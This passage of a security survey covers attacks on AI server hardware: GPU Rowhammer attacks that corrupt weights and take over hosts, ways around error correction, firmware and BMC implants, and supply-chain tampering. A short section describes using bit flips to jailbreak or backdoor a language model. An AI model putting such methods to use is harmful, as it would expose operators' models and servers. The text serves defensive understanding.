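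A government may not need an interposer. The survey speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, in which case a government could demand them. Johnson and colleagues partly confirm this for Intel's SGX. Intel stores a copy of the root key from which it derives each processor's certification key. Anyone who obtained that copy could forge reports without entering a data centre.

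Excluding physical attacks is most harmful in networks that anyone can join with a valid report, because the attacker may own the server. Blockchain projects use such networks, and some rent out GPUs for AI. According to the survey, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already required operators to be approved or began to. The survey also notes that adding independent operators helps catch wrong answers, because one honest operator can expose a discrepancy, but makes secrets (such as model weights) less safe, because any one operator can leak them.

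### Guards, sensors and start-up tests

If a chip does not resist physical attacks, the provider has to keep attackers away from it. The survey describes armed guards, biometric checks and several layers of access control at large providers. It calls an interposer attack there "loud", because someone has to bring in the equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. But it says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and a technician who replaces faulty modules all day has that much time. The guards also work for the provider, so they don't protect a customer if the provider itself decides to carry out an attack.

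Hardware security modules, small devices that store a company's most important keys, can use tamper detection to erase the keys when someone opens the case. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that a processor can hardly protect a whole server against physical attacks without such a mechanism. Tamper detection is harder to use on a server than on a small sealed box because technicians have to open the server for repairs. Soldering the memory to the board would slow an attacker down, but another reader objected that there is no good way to show through attestation that the memory is soldered. Placing memory in the same package as the processor, as Nvidia does on the H100, works better.

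Start-up tests add little overhead and stop BadRAM. They fail against devices that begin tampering only after start-up, like Battering RAM, and against devices that only record memory traffic. An operator could also look for memory that runs unusually slowly, which might have exposed the earlier DDR5 interposers but not DDRop.

Programs can partly close the first gap themselves. A news report quoted under Schneier's post describes the researchers' stopgap, in which the program stores a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that ciphertexts stop repeating. This doubles memory use, which is acceptable for keys but not for a large model, and it doesn't restore freshness.

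### Proving where a machine is

After TEE.fail, several networks began to check where a machine is or which processor it contains. Attestation certifies what code is running but not where, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*. According to the Ritual survey, someone could start Google's published firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looked exactly like one from Google's cloud. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that a machine runs in its cloud, but customers then have to trust more of Microsoft's software.

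Sakurai's TEE Anchor relies on each processor having a unique identifier. An organization issues a signed certificate for each processor in its guarded buildings. The customer checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in it matches one of these certificates. A report from a server outside those buildings carries a different identifier, even if an attacker forged the report with a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also cancel a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

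Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way but cover only Intel's chips. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies them. A more thorough scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), also checks the host's hypervisor using a trusted platform module. Sakurai objects that this takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds the module's own weaknesses. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who work on DCEA, think Intel's simpler scheme may be enough where one company owns the building, the hardware and the host software, or where contracts bind the companies involved. They recommend DCEA where the companies distrust one another.

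All of these schemes rely on the owner's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could take an approved machine out of the building, and that it would keep passing the check until its certificate expired or someone updated the inventory. Sakurai excludes attackers who get into the organization's own buildings or tamper with a server before delivery. For tampering before delivery, he suggests resetting the machine's keys when it arrives, so that any key stolen in transit is useless.

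Location checks therefore put the operator back in the trusted computing base. The enclave still keeps out an intruder who has the operator's passwords, but the customer must trust the operator not to open the machine. A developer who cannot accept that must wait for processors with better memory encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption in its current chips, so servers bought today will have both gaps for as long as they run.

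## Experiments that corrupt GPU memory

Battering RAM and DDRop tamper with memory through a device on the wiring. Rowhammer tampers with it using only software that repeatedly reads the same memory locations. Researchers had used Rowhammer against CPU memory for about ten years before anyone showed, in 2025, that it also works on a separate graphics card, whose memory holds a model's weights while the model runs.

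### How reading memory can change it

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. To read anything in a row, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows on either side. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, some cells in those neighboring rows lose so much charge that their bits flip. The program never accesses the row that changes, so the processor's access checks don't prevent the flips.

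Memory has become easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first bit flips appeared after 139,000 row activations on DDR3 memory, 10,000 on the later DDR4 and 4,800 on LPDDR4, a low-power type.

GPUs still looked like poor targets. Nvidia doesn't publish which addresses belong to the same bank (a block of rows within a memory chip), so an attacker can't tell which rows are neighbours. A GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory, compared with about 60 for a CPU, so an attacker can fit in fewer activations between refreshes. The memory chips may also have an undocumented defence called target row refresh, which detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early.

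The University of Toronto team overcame all three obstacles. Switching between two rows of the same bank takes longer than other accesses, so the researchers timed accesses to find which addresses shared a bank. They ran many threads in parallel to reach nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period, five times the single-thread rate. The refresh defence can track only a limited number of rows, so they also activated decoy rows to keep it from tracking the real one. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory, they flipped eight bits in four banks.

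### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight flips in half a gigabyte sounds harmless, but a single one can ruin a model. A 16-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit, five exponent bits (which give a number e) and ten fraction bits (which give f). Its value is

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and f is 0. The damage depends on which bit flips:

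| Bit flipped | Exponent bits afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 01110 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 01110 | 0.5005 |
| Sign | 01110 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 01111 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | **1**1110 | **32,768** |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Almost every weight in a trained network is smaller than 2, so this bit is almost always 0. A neuron adds up the products of its weights and inputs, and one enormous product outweighs all the others. The error then spreads through the later layers.

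In the GPUHammer experiment, a single bit flip lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. On their website, Lin and colleagues report a worst-case fall from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories.

Models that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are less fragile, because a single bit flip can change a weight by at most half its range. But they also use scale factors, often in a floating-point format, and a flip in a scale factor distorts many weights at once.

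### From GPU memory to the host

An attacker can do far more by flipping a bit in a page table. GPUs, like CPUs, use these tables to find a program's data, and Nvidia's GPUs keep them in the same memory as users' data. If a flip makes one of the attacker's addresses point to another of his page tables, he can edit that table like ordinary data. He can then point his addresses at any location, including other programs' memory.

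Three attacks that became public in April 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used this idea. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hammering six banks of an A6000 produced 34 flips, nine of them in useful positions. Finding a useful flip took about three hours on average, after which the attack took less than 20 seconds.

The researchers used their access to all of the GPU's memory to copy the weights of a language model from a running server. They also stole another program's private encryption keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. Rowhammer is a fault attack, but here it also broke confidentiality, and did so much faster than the side channels that leak a model a few bytes at a time.

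The host computer's input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is supposed to limit which areas of main memory the GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge could take over the host only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU has to leave open the memory areas where the GPU exchanges messages with its driver, and the driver did not validate the data it read there. A message with a false length made the driver write past the end of its buffer. Because the driver runs with kernel privileges, the researchers could use this to gain full administrator rights on the host. They found dozens of places where the driver uses such values without checking them.

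The IOMMU worked as designed in this attack, since the GPU never reached memory outside its permitted areas. The weakness was in the driver, which Nvidia can fix in software. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted.

### GPUThor gets past the refresh defence

All of these attacks produced few bit flips because they activated every row about equally often, so most activations went to decoys. In GPUHammer, the row meant to cause the flips received roughly 17,000 activations per refresh period. The most sensitive cells on the cards tested later need between 12,300 and 15,800 to flip, so GPUHammer only just exceeded the minimum.

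Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the number to as many as 110,000 by activating the important row much more often than the decoys. Researchers had done this on CPUs, but a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation. The Toronto team found a way to prevent this. They also found that the memory performs protective refreshes much less often than earlier work had assumed, leaving more time to hammer between them.

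With error correction off, they hammered four banks on each of four cards:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Time to control GPU memory with GPUHammer's method | With GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The times include the search for a usable bit flip and end when the attacker can read and write all of the GPU's memory. They exclude the final step to the host.

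The rates are close to the highest that researchers have found on CPUs, about 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4. At these rates, two or three flips are also much more likely to land close together, which matters for error correction.

### How three flips defeat error correction

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The type on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. A toy version that stores each bit four times has the same limits. The only valid groups are 0000 and 1111, and the memory repairs an error by choosing the nearer one. Suppose it originally stored 0000:

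| Flips | Memory now holds | What error correction does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000 |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid groups are equally near |
| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong, and carries on |

Nvidia keeps its error-correcting code secret, but Lin and colleagues infer from its behaviour that one byte of check bits protects every 16 bytes of data. With error correction off, their four cards had 387 places where two bits flipped within 16 bytes and two places, both on the A5000, where three did.

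The team could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the other three were cloud machines whose provider didn't allow it. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without reporting a problem.

The researchers could take over the host with either a silent or a detected memory error. The silent error was easier to exploit because the GPU kept running and the rest of the GPUBreach attack worked as before, even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the driver shuts down every program on the GPU, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the GPU keeps using the corrupted data, including page tables. The researchers had prepared the attack in advance, so they needed less than a millisecond to gain administrator rights on the host. The attack after a detected error works only with the IOMMU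 off, and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for it.

Error correction slows the attack, increasing the time needed to find usable errors on the A6000 from less than a minute to about four days. Once the attacker has found them, gaining control of the GPU's memory takes under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack reached the host on all four cards with error correction on, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000.

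A less skilled attacker could keep crashing the card. The A6000 suffered about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one requires a reset. If a cloud machine takes about 20 minutes to recover, it would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. The card also disables rows with such errors and runs out of spare rows after eight errors in the same bank. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours, which qualified it for replacement as defective, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

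| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Works with the IOMMU on? | Works with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (July 2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Not relevant | No |
| GeForge (April 2026) | 18 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | 45 | Control of the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 758 | Control of the host | No | No |
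| GPUThor (August 2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes, after a silent error | Yes |

### Nvidia's response

After GPUHammer, Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). This was sound advice against the attacks known at the time, but error correction uses about 6 percent of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

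Nvidia learned of GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and published a new notice in August, shortly before the researchers' paper came out. Nvidia still advises customers to turn on error correction, but to combine it with a working IOMMU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that shares computing power among US research institutions. It also advises them to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares their GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance.

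These precautions do not repair the underlying flaw. OSG notes that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because it is in the hardware. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Limit" is more accurate, since the silent error got through with the IOMMU on, although the researchers found only one such error in four days of hammering with one data pattern.

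*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers advise operators not to share GPUs between customers and to restrict untrusted programs. Monitoring also helps, but it has gaps because a silent error doesn't use up a spare row, and the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

Nvidia could make the attacks harder by having its driver keep page tables away from users' data. A full solution probably needs either new memory, such as chips that count every row's activations, or a cryptographic check that detects altered page tables.

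### Ruining a model and steering it

An attacker who only wants to ruin a model has little need to choose a particular bit, because the model has millions or billions of top exponent bits and flipping one may be enough. GPUBreach also ruined models without touching their weights, by changing a single instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations, while it was in GPU memory. All five image models tested fell to about 0.1 percent accuracy, and their speed changed by less than 7 percent. A check of the weights would find nothing wrong, but an operator would soon notice a model that answers at random.

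A controlled change is more dangerous because the model otherwise keeps working normally. An attacker might remove its refusals (a jailbreak) or plant a back door, which makes it misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that used Rowhammer on a GPU to jailbreak language models. According to *PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, a jailbreak takes 25 or fewer bit flips. But each flip has to hit a particular bit, and on a card with eight known flips, the attacker has little choice of which bits to change.

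An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write to all of its memory, so he can set any weight to any value without having to aim bit flips at it. He still has to know which changes produce the behaviour he wants, which is easier with an open model or a stolen copy. GPUBreach showed that an attacker could read a language model's weights and alter code, but it did not use this access to steer a model. Attestation would probably not reveal such a change, because it measures the software at startup.

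### Which GPUs and which attackers

The successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, mainly workstation models from Nvidia's 2020 Ampere generation. Large data-centre accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips.

There is little evidence on whether HBM is vulnerable to bit flips. GPUThor reports no flips on the A30, the only card with HBM it tested, or on several newer cards with GDDR6 or the faster GDDR6X. However, the tests covered only one gigabyte on each card and used patterns developed for older cards. In separate laboratory tests, other researchers attached HBM2 chips to special equipment and produced flips after about 20,000 activations. HBM is therefore not immune, but no one appears to have flipped bits in it from a program running on a GPU.

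HBM3, which the H100 uses, has additional error correction inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues expect this to hide single bit flips but not several at once. Newer data-centre GPUs can also confine the effects of a detected error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder to crash other customers' programs. The GPUBreach paper lists GPUs in confidential mode as untested.

In every case the attacker must already be able to run their own program on the GPU. The attacker could be a customer who shares a GPU with others, an employee with an ordinary account on a company's research cluster, or an intruder who has stolen such an account, but not someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot. These people can normally access only their own work, but on a vulnerable card the attack could give them every model in the GPU's memory and administrator rights on the server.

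## Cases of malicious and vulnerable firmware

An intruder with administrator rights on a server normally loses them when the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the software. An intruder who has also changed the firmware can keep them. An AI server gives such an intruder several places to hide, because many of its parts are small computers with firmware of their own:

| Firmware | What it can reach |
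|---|---|
| Start-up firmware (UEFI) | Everything that starts after it, including the kernel and hypervisor; part of it stays active while the server runs |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | The server's power, console and operating-system installation, and often the start-up firmware |
| GPU | Weights and conversations in GPU memory, and any main memory that the IOMMU leaves open |
| Network card | Any traffic that the applications have not encrypted, main memory within the IOMMU's limits, and in many clusters GPU memory |
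| Storage drives | Every file on the drive, though only in encrypted form if the software encrypts it first |

Plug-in accelerator boards can add to this list. A board can have a gateway processor with its own flash memory, and each accelerator may have its own flash too, according to an article by the chip-security company Rambus in Semiconductor Engineering.

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove a firmware implant, because it replaces only what is on the disks and the start-up firmware is stored in a flash chip on the main board. The operating system can't reliably detect the implant either, because it relies on what the device's own firmware reports. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is even harder to inspect. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, HPE's version, iLO, has its own processor, memory, storage and network card and runs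 separately from the operating system. Security software on the server therefore never detects its activity.

Confidential computing is supposed to work even if the main-board firmware is hostile. But Fabricked and Mior both started with altered main-board firmware, so firmware flaws can endanger enclaves as well.

### Implants found in use

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes the first known discovery of a UEFI implant on a victim's computer. Most of the implant's targets were government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. ESET, a Slovak security company, linked the implant to Sednit, a hacking group also called Fancy Bear, which the US Department of Justice has named as responsible for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee.

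Sednit took an old version of LoJack, a program that helps owners find stolen laptops, and changed a few dozen bytes so that it reported to Sednit's servers. It also copied LoJack's method of surviving a disk replacement, in which a module in the firmware writes the program onto the Windows disk each time the computer starts, before Windows loads.

ESET thinks Sednit installed the module through a back door it already had on the machine, but isn't certain. The installer worked only if the flash chip's write protection was misconfigured or the chipset was old. Secure Boot would not have helped, because it uses the contents of the flash chip as its root of trust and checks only code from elsewhere. To remove the implant, the owner had to rewrite the flash chip or replace the main board.

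In December 2021, the Tehran company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, the first known implant in a BMC. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* says attackers had used it against organizations in Iran since 2020. It gave them full control of the server, and they used it to wipe the disks repeatedly, probably to destroy evidence. It also blocked firmware updates and faked the messages, logs and version number that an administrator would see after a successful one.

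HPE (2022) says that the flaw affected iLO 4, an older model, and that the company released a fix in 2017. Installing the fix did not necessarily protect customers, because an attacker could put the old firmware back on most of these servers. An attacker could reach iLO through its network port or from the server's operating system, so unplugging its network cable was not enough. The Hacker News (2021) reports that it is unknown how the attackers first got into the victims' networks.

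BlackLotus is a bootkit, so it replaces the bootloader on the disk rather than the firmware. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirmed that it could run on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot on, which no publicly known bootkit had done before. It had been on sale for $5,000 on hacking forums since at least October 2022. It turned off Windows Defender and other protections, then downloaded any programs its operator chose.

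BlackLotus bypassed Secure Boot by bringing its own copies of old, vulnerable Microsoft boot files. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not revoked the old versions, so their signatures were still valid. ESET found few samples and could not tell how they had reached victims.

Other cases have followed the same two patterns:

- MosaicRegressor, which Kaspersky reported in 2020, was the second firmware implant found in use (Dark Reading (2020)). Its targets were diplomats and aid organizations.
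- CosmicStrand, also from Kaspersky, infected Gigabyte and ASUS main boards with one particular chipset. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* reports that the attackers may have used physical access, malware already on the machine, or a flaw that these boards shared.
- Glupteba, a criminal network of infected computers, had gained a bootkit by February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *UEFI Bootkit*.
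- Bootkitty, from November 2024, was the first UEFI bootkit for Linux, the system most AI servers run. It was an experiment by students in South Korea, not a tool that attackers had used.

### What the known cases leave out

These reports prove that attackers use firmware implants, but not how often, because the known cases include only implants that failed to stay hidden. CosmicStrand, for example, had been in use since late 2016. A Chinese company described an early variant in 2017, but Kaspersky and most other Western security firms missed it, and Kaspersky published its full analysis only in 2022 (Packet Storm's *Discovery Of New UEFI Rootkit Exposes An Ugly Truth*).

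Researchers also find implants mainly where they have tools to look for them. ESET could confirm that Sednit had installed its firmware module on a real machine only because ESET had recently added a UEFI scanner to its product. Such products run on millions of Windows PCs. Few organizations have comparable tools for BMCs, and hardly any can inspect the firmware of a GPU or network card.

No published report of a firmware implant names an AI developer as the victim. This is weak evidence that no AI developer has been a victim, because few cases are known and companies are under little pressure to publicize a break-in.

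### Flaws in management controllers

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is designed to take commands over a network, so its firmware is the easiest in a server for a remote attacker to reach. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could connect to the remote-management interface could bypass the login, then install malicious firmware or permanently disable the server. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium found that HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, was among the vulnerable models.

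Three months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not say who had exploited it or who the victims were.

A signature check should stop an intruder who has passed the login from installing altered firmware. Nvidia's security researchers found a way around this check on servers from Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers. Supermicro's update files contain a table that lists which parts the signature covers. An attacker could supply a false table, so that the baseboard management controller (BMC) checked an untouched copy of the genuine code and installed something else. Supermicro published a fix in January 2025. In September, the firmware-security company Binarly showed a way around the fix and a second, similar flaw that also defeated the BMC's hardware root of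 trust. The attacker needs administrator access to the BMC, and Supermicro said it knew of no attacks.

In August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers from eight vendors. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that some of the devices controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had a web login with no password. An attacker could previously get into about 12 percent of the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on internal company networks without cracking a password. The new vulnerabilities raised that share to about a third.

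Accounts of his internet scans differ. Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (2026) reports 86,000 exposed controllers, 75,000 of them with a flaw from 2013 that lets a stranger obtain a scrambled copy of the password. Network World reports 51,000 devices that responded over IPMI, the usual management protocol, and at most 25,000 that released such a copy. Neither article explains the difference. Even the lower figure is high for a thirteen-year-old flaw. However, runZero sells products that find such devices, so it benefits from the attention.

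Open-source firmware can also be vulnerable. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges. Supermicro uses OpenBMC in its newest servers, and Nvidia also builds on it.

Large cloud providers normally put their BMCs on a separate network that customers can't reach. This blocks most outsiders, but not an intruder who has taken over an administrator's computer on that network.

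### Flaws in microcode and start-up firmware

CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in AMD processors that Google researchers disclosed in February 2025, let an administrator change how the processor works. Processors accept microcode updates only if the maker has signed them. The signature covers a short fingerprint of the update, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can make a second update with the same fingerprint. AMD calculated this fingerprint with CMAC, a method that is safe only while its key is secret. Anyone who knows the key can calculate a block of filler that gives a malicious update the same fingerprint as a genuine one.

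The key was an example from a NIST publication, and AMD had used it since its first Zen processors in 2017. As a harmless demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. An attacker could have weakened encryption keys or broken into confidential virtual machines, because SEV-SNP relies on the microcode to keep the hypervisor out.

Microcode changes disappear when the processor loses power, so this flaw alone does not give an attacker a lasting implant. AMD replaced the fingerprint method and updated its attestation reports so that customers can check for the fix.

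A flaw in start-up firmware can affect nearly every server maker because most build on the same open-source code, EDK II. In October 2026, a 16-year-old flaw became public in EDK II's code for starting a computer over a network. Data centres use this function to install operating systems on many servers. An attacker who can send a malformed message to a server while it starts this way may be able to run code before the operating system loads.

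Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found the flaw, CVE-2026-97631. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, they had arranged to keep it private until January 2027, but AMI published a fix and a description of the flaw months early. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most server makers had passed it on. TechRadar knew of no attacks. TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server* notes that not every server is exposed and that an attack requires more than an internet connection.

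Such flaws are common in start-up firmware. Binarly (2026) has collected 80,000 firmware images from every major vendor. It reports that 98 percent of those released in 2025 contain at least one high-severity vulnerability, although the average number per image is falling. A quarter of the device models it follows have had no update for two years. Binarly sells firmware analysis, and a high severity rating doesn't mean an attacker can exploit the flaw on a particular server.

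### Hardware altered before delivery

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. The chips supposedly connected to the BMC and opened a back door at almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested boards and found no malicious chips. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware expert whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said he was uneasy because the story closely matched hypothetical examples he had given the reporters. Bloomberg repeated its central claims in 2021 and has never withdrawn them, but nobody has publicly produced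 one of the chips.

Adding a malicious device to a circuit board is technically possible. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson showed that a small device on the wiring of a Supermicro board could alter the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC) as the BMC read it. A year later, Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of equipment to solder a chip into a Cisco firewall, and the chip gave him administrator access. But an attacker who can reach the board can usually get the same result by rewriting its firmware, which leaves no added chip for an inspector to find.

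The evidence of tampering during delivery is much stronger. In an internal document, a manager at the US National Security Agency described how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to their targets. Edward Snowden leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014.

Changing the processor chip itself is harder, but university teams have shown it is feasible. In 2008, researchers at the University of Illinois added 1,341 logic gates to a simple processor design, enough to secretly bypass its memory protection. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described how changing the electrical properties of a few transistors would make a random-number generator predictable. The layout stays the same, so ordinary inspection under a microscope would not reveal the change.

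In 2016, a University of Michigan team had a chip made with a back door called A2. Its main part is a tiny capacitor that stores a little charge each time a certain wire switches. In normal use, the charge leaks away. A program that makes the wire switch very rapidly fills the capacitor, which then flips the bit that grants administrator privileges. The chip behaves normally in tests that don't run such a program. Someone at the factory could add this circuit without the designer's knowledge.

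Inspectors can sometimes find such changes. In 2023, researchers in Germany and Belgium compared electron-microscope images of four chips against altered copies of their designs and found 37 of the 40 differences. They missed three on the most modern chip, whose 28-nanometre technology is far coarser than that of current GPUs. The method also destroys the chip and requires the maker's design files, which a cloud customer doesn't have.

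None of these experiments involved an AI accelerator, and no public case shows that anyone has planted a trojan inside a commercial processor.

### Signed firmware and measured boot

Requiring signed firmware protects a device only while the maker's private key stays secret. In 2023, criminals broke into the computer maker MSI and published files that included Intel Boot Guard keys used on more than 100 MSI products. Boot Guard checks the start-up firmware from within the processor and chipset, and ESET says it would have stopped LoJax. Each computer with Boot Guard permanently records which key to accept, so MSI could not replace the leaked keys on machines it had already sold.

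Some hardware makers never replaced the test keys in their firmware. In 2024, Binarly found that Secure Boot on hundreds of products from companies including Dell, Intel and Supermicro relied on sample keys that AMI had supplied and labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one of these keys had already leaked online.

Old signed versions of software remain a problem even when the signing key is secure, as BlackLotus shows. Microsoft could not simply revoke the vulnerable files, because many computers still needed them to start. It has published instructions for revoking the certificate used to sign them, but heise online's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment* reports that few organizations have followed the instructions because the process is cumbersome. Heise expects the problem to end when the certificate expires in October 2026. That seems optimistic, because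 start-up firmware generally ignores expiry dates.

Measured boot records a changed bootloader even if its signature is valid, but the record is useful only if something checks it. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, can do this automatically, because the trusted platform module (TPM) releases the disk key only if the measurements match. BlackLotus would have failed this check and the owner would have seen a recovery screen, so its installer used the administrator rights it already had to suspend BitLocker before changing anything. A remote verifier that releases a model key only if the measurements match is harder to switch off, because the attacker doesn't control it.

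The EDK II flaw lets an attacker get around measured boot in another way, by taking over a genuine, signed driver after the server has measured it.

Many servers have a separate TPM chip. Someone with physical access can tap the chip's link to the processor, or reset the chip without resetting the processor. A reset returns the chip's registers to zero, and the attacker can then enter the measurements of a clean start. *Not Discrete Enough* (2025) argues that these attacks make separate TPM chips inherently insecure for measured boot.

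### Separate roots of trust and recovery

Server makers increasingly use a dedicated root of trust to check other firmware before it runs. Two open-source projects provide designs for one. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, is a complete security chip that can sit on a main board and check the flash of other components. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a block that a chip maker builds into a larger chip, such as a CPU or GPU. Caliptra starts first, checks and measures the larger chip's firmware, and signs the results for attestation.

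Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes, which they can't do with most of the firmware in this section. But a customer can't easily tell whether the factory built the published design. Each root of trust also protects only the parts it checks, so a server with Caliptra in its GPUs may still have an unprotected network card. The checking code can also be wrong, as it was in Supermicro's BMCs. Rambus suggests that the root of trust should keep hashing the firmware while the server runs, which would catch some changes after start-up but not a flaw in the original code.

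NIST's Special Publication 800-193, from 2018, assumes that protection will sometimes fail. It calls for devices that accept only authentic updates, detect corrupted firmware or critical settings, and can restore a good copy. That copy must be stored where the running firmware can't change it, and a protected component must restore it. Otherwise the repair depends on the infected part, as updates did on servers infected with iLOBleed.

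Recovery from the protected copy may restore an old firmware version with a known flaw, so the device needs the latest update before it goes back on the network.

### Restoring an old state

Reinstalling old but genuine software or data is called rollback. To stop it, a chip can use fuses to record the lowest firmware version it will accept. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so this minimum version can only rise. But the number of fuses is limited, and an operator who finds that a new version crashes can't go back to the previous one. That makes operators reluctant to use the protection.

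Fuses are impractical for data that changes every day, such as a count of wrong PINs. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Berlin, tests how well PCs protect this count. In most new PCs, the TPM is a program inside the processor package, and it keeps its data in the main board's flash chip. Encryption stops an attacker from editing the data, but flash has the same freshness problem as memory, because the attacker can save a copy before guessing PINs and put it back when the TPM locks.

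Newer flash chips contain a counter that is supposed to only go up. When the processor saves new TPM data, it raises the counter and stores the new number with the data. If the attacker copies the data when the counter is at 41 and restores it when the counter has reached 46, the processor detects the mismatch at the next start and rejects the old data.

Seven of the nine computers in the study rejected a simple rollback. The other two, AMD desktops without a rollback counter, accepted the old data. The researchers then defeated the counter in two ways, using a cheap interposer on the flash chip's wiring. AMD's processors send the chip a request to raise the counter but don't check that it has done so, so the interposer can discard the request. When their supply voltage drops briefly at the right moment, flash chips from Winbond, the largest maker of this type, leak the key that authenticates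 their replies. With that key, the interposer can report any counter value the attacker wants.

After 32 wrong guesses, the TPM normally allows one guess every ten minutes. Trying all one million six-digit PINs at that rate would take about 19 years.

| | Guesses per minute during the attack | Longest search normally | Longest search during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit Windows Hello PIN, AMD laptop | 4.14 | 69 days | 40 hours |
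| 6-digit BitLocker PIN, Intel laptop with a Winbond chip | 34.1 | 19 years | 20 days |

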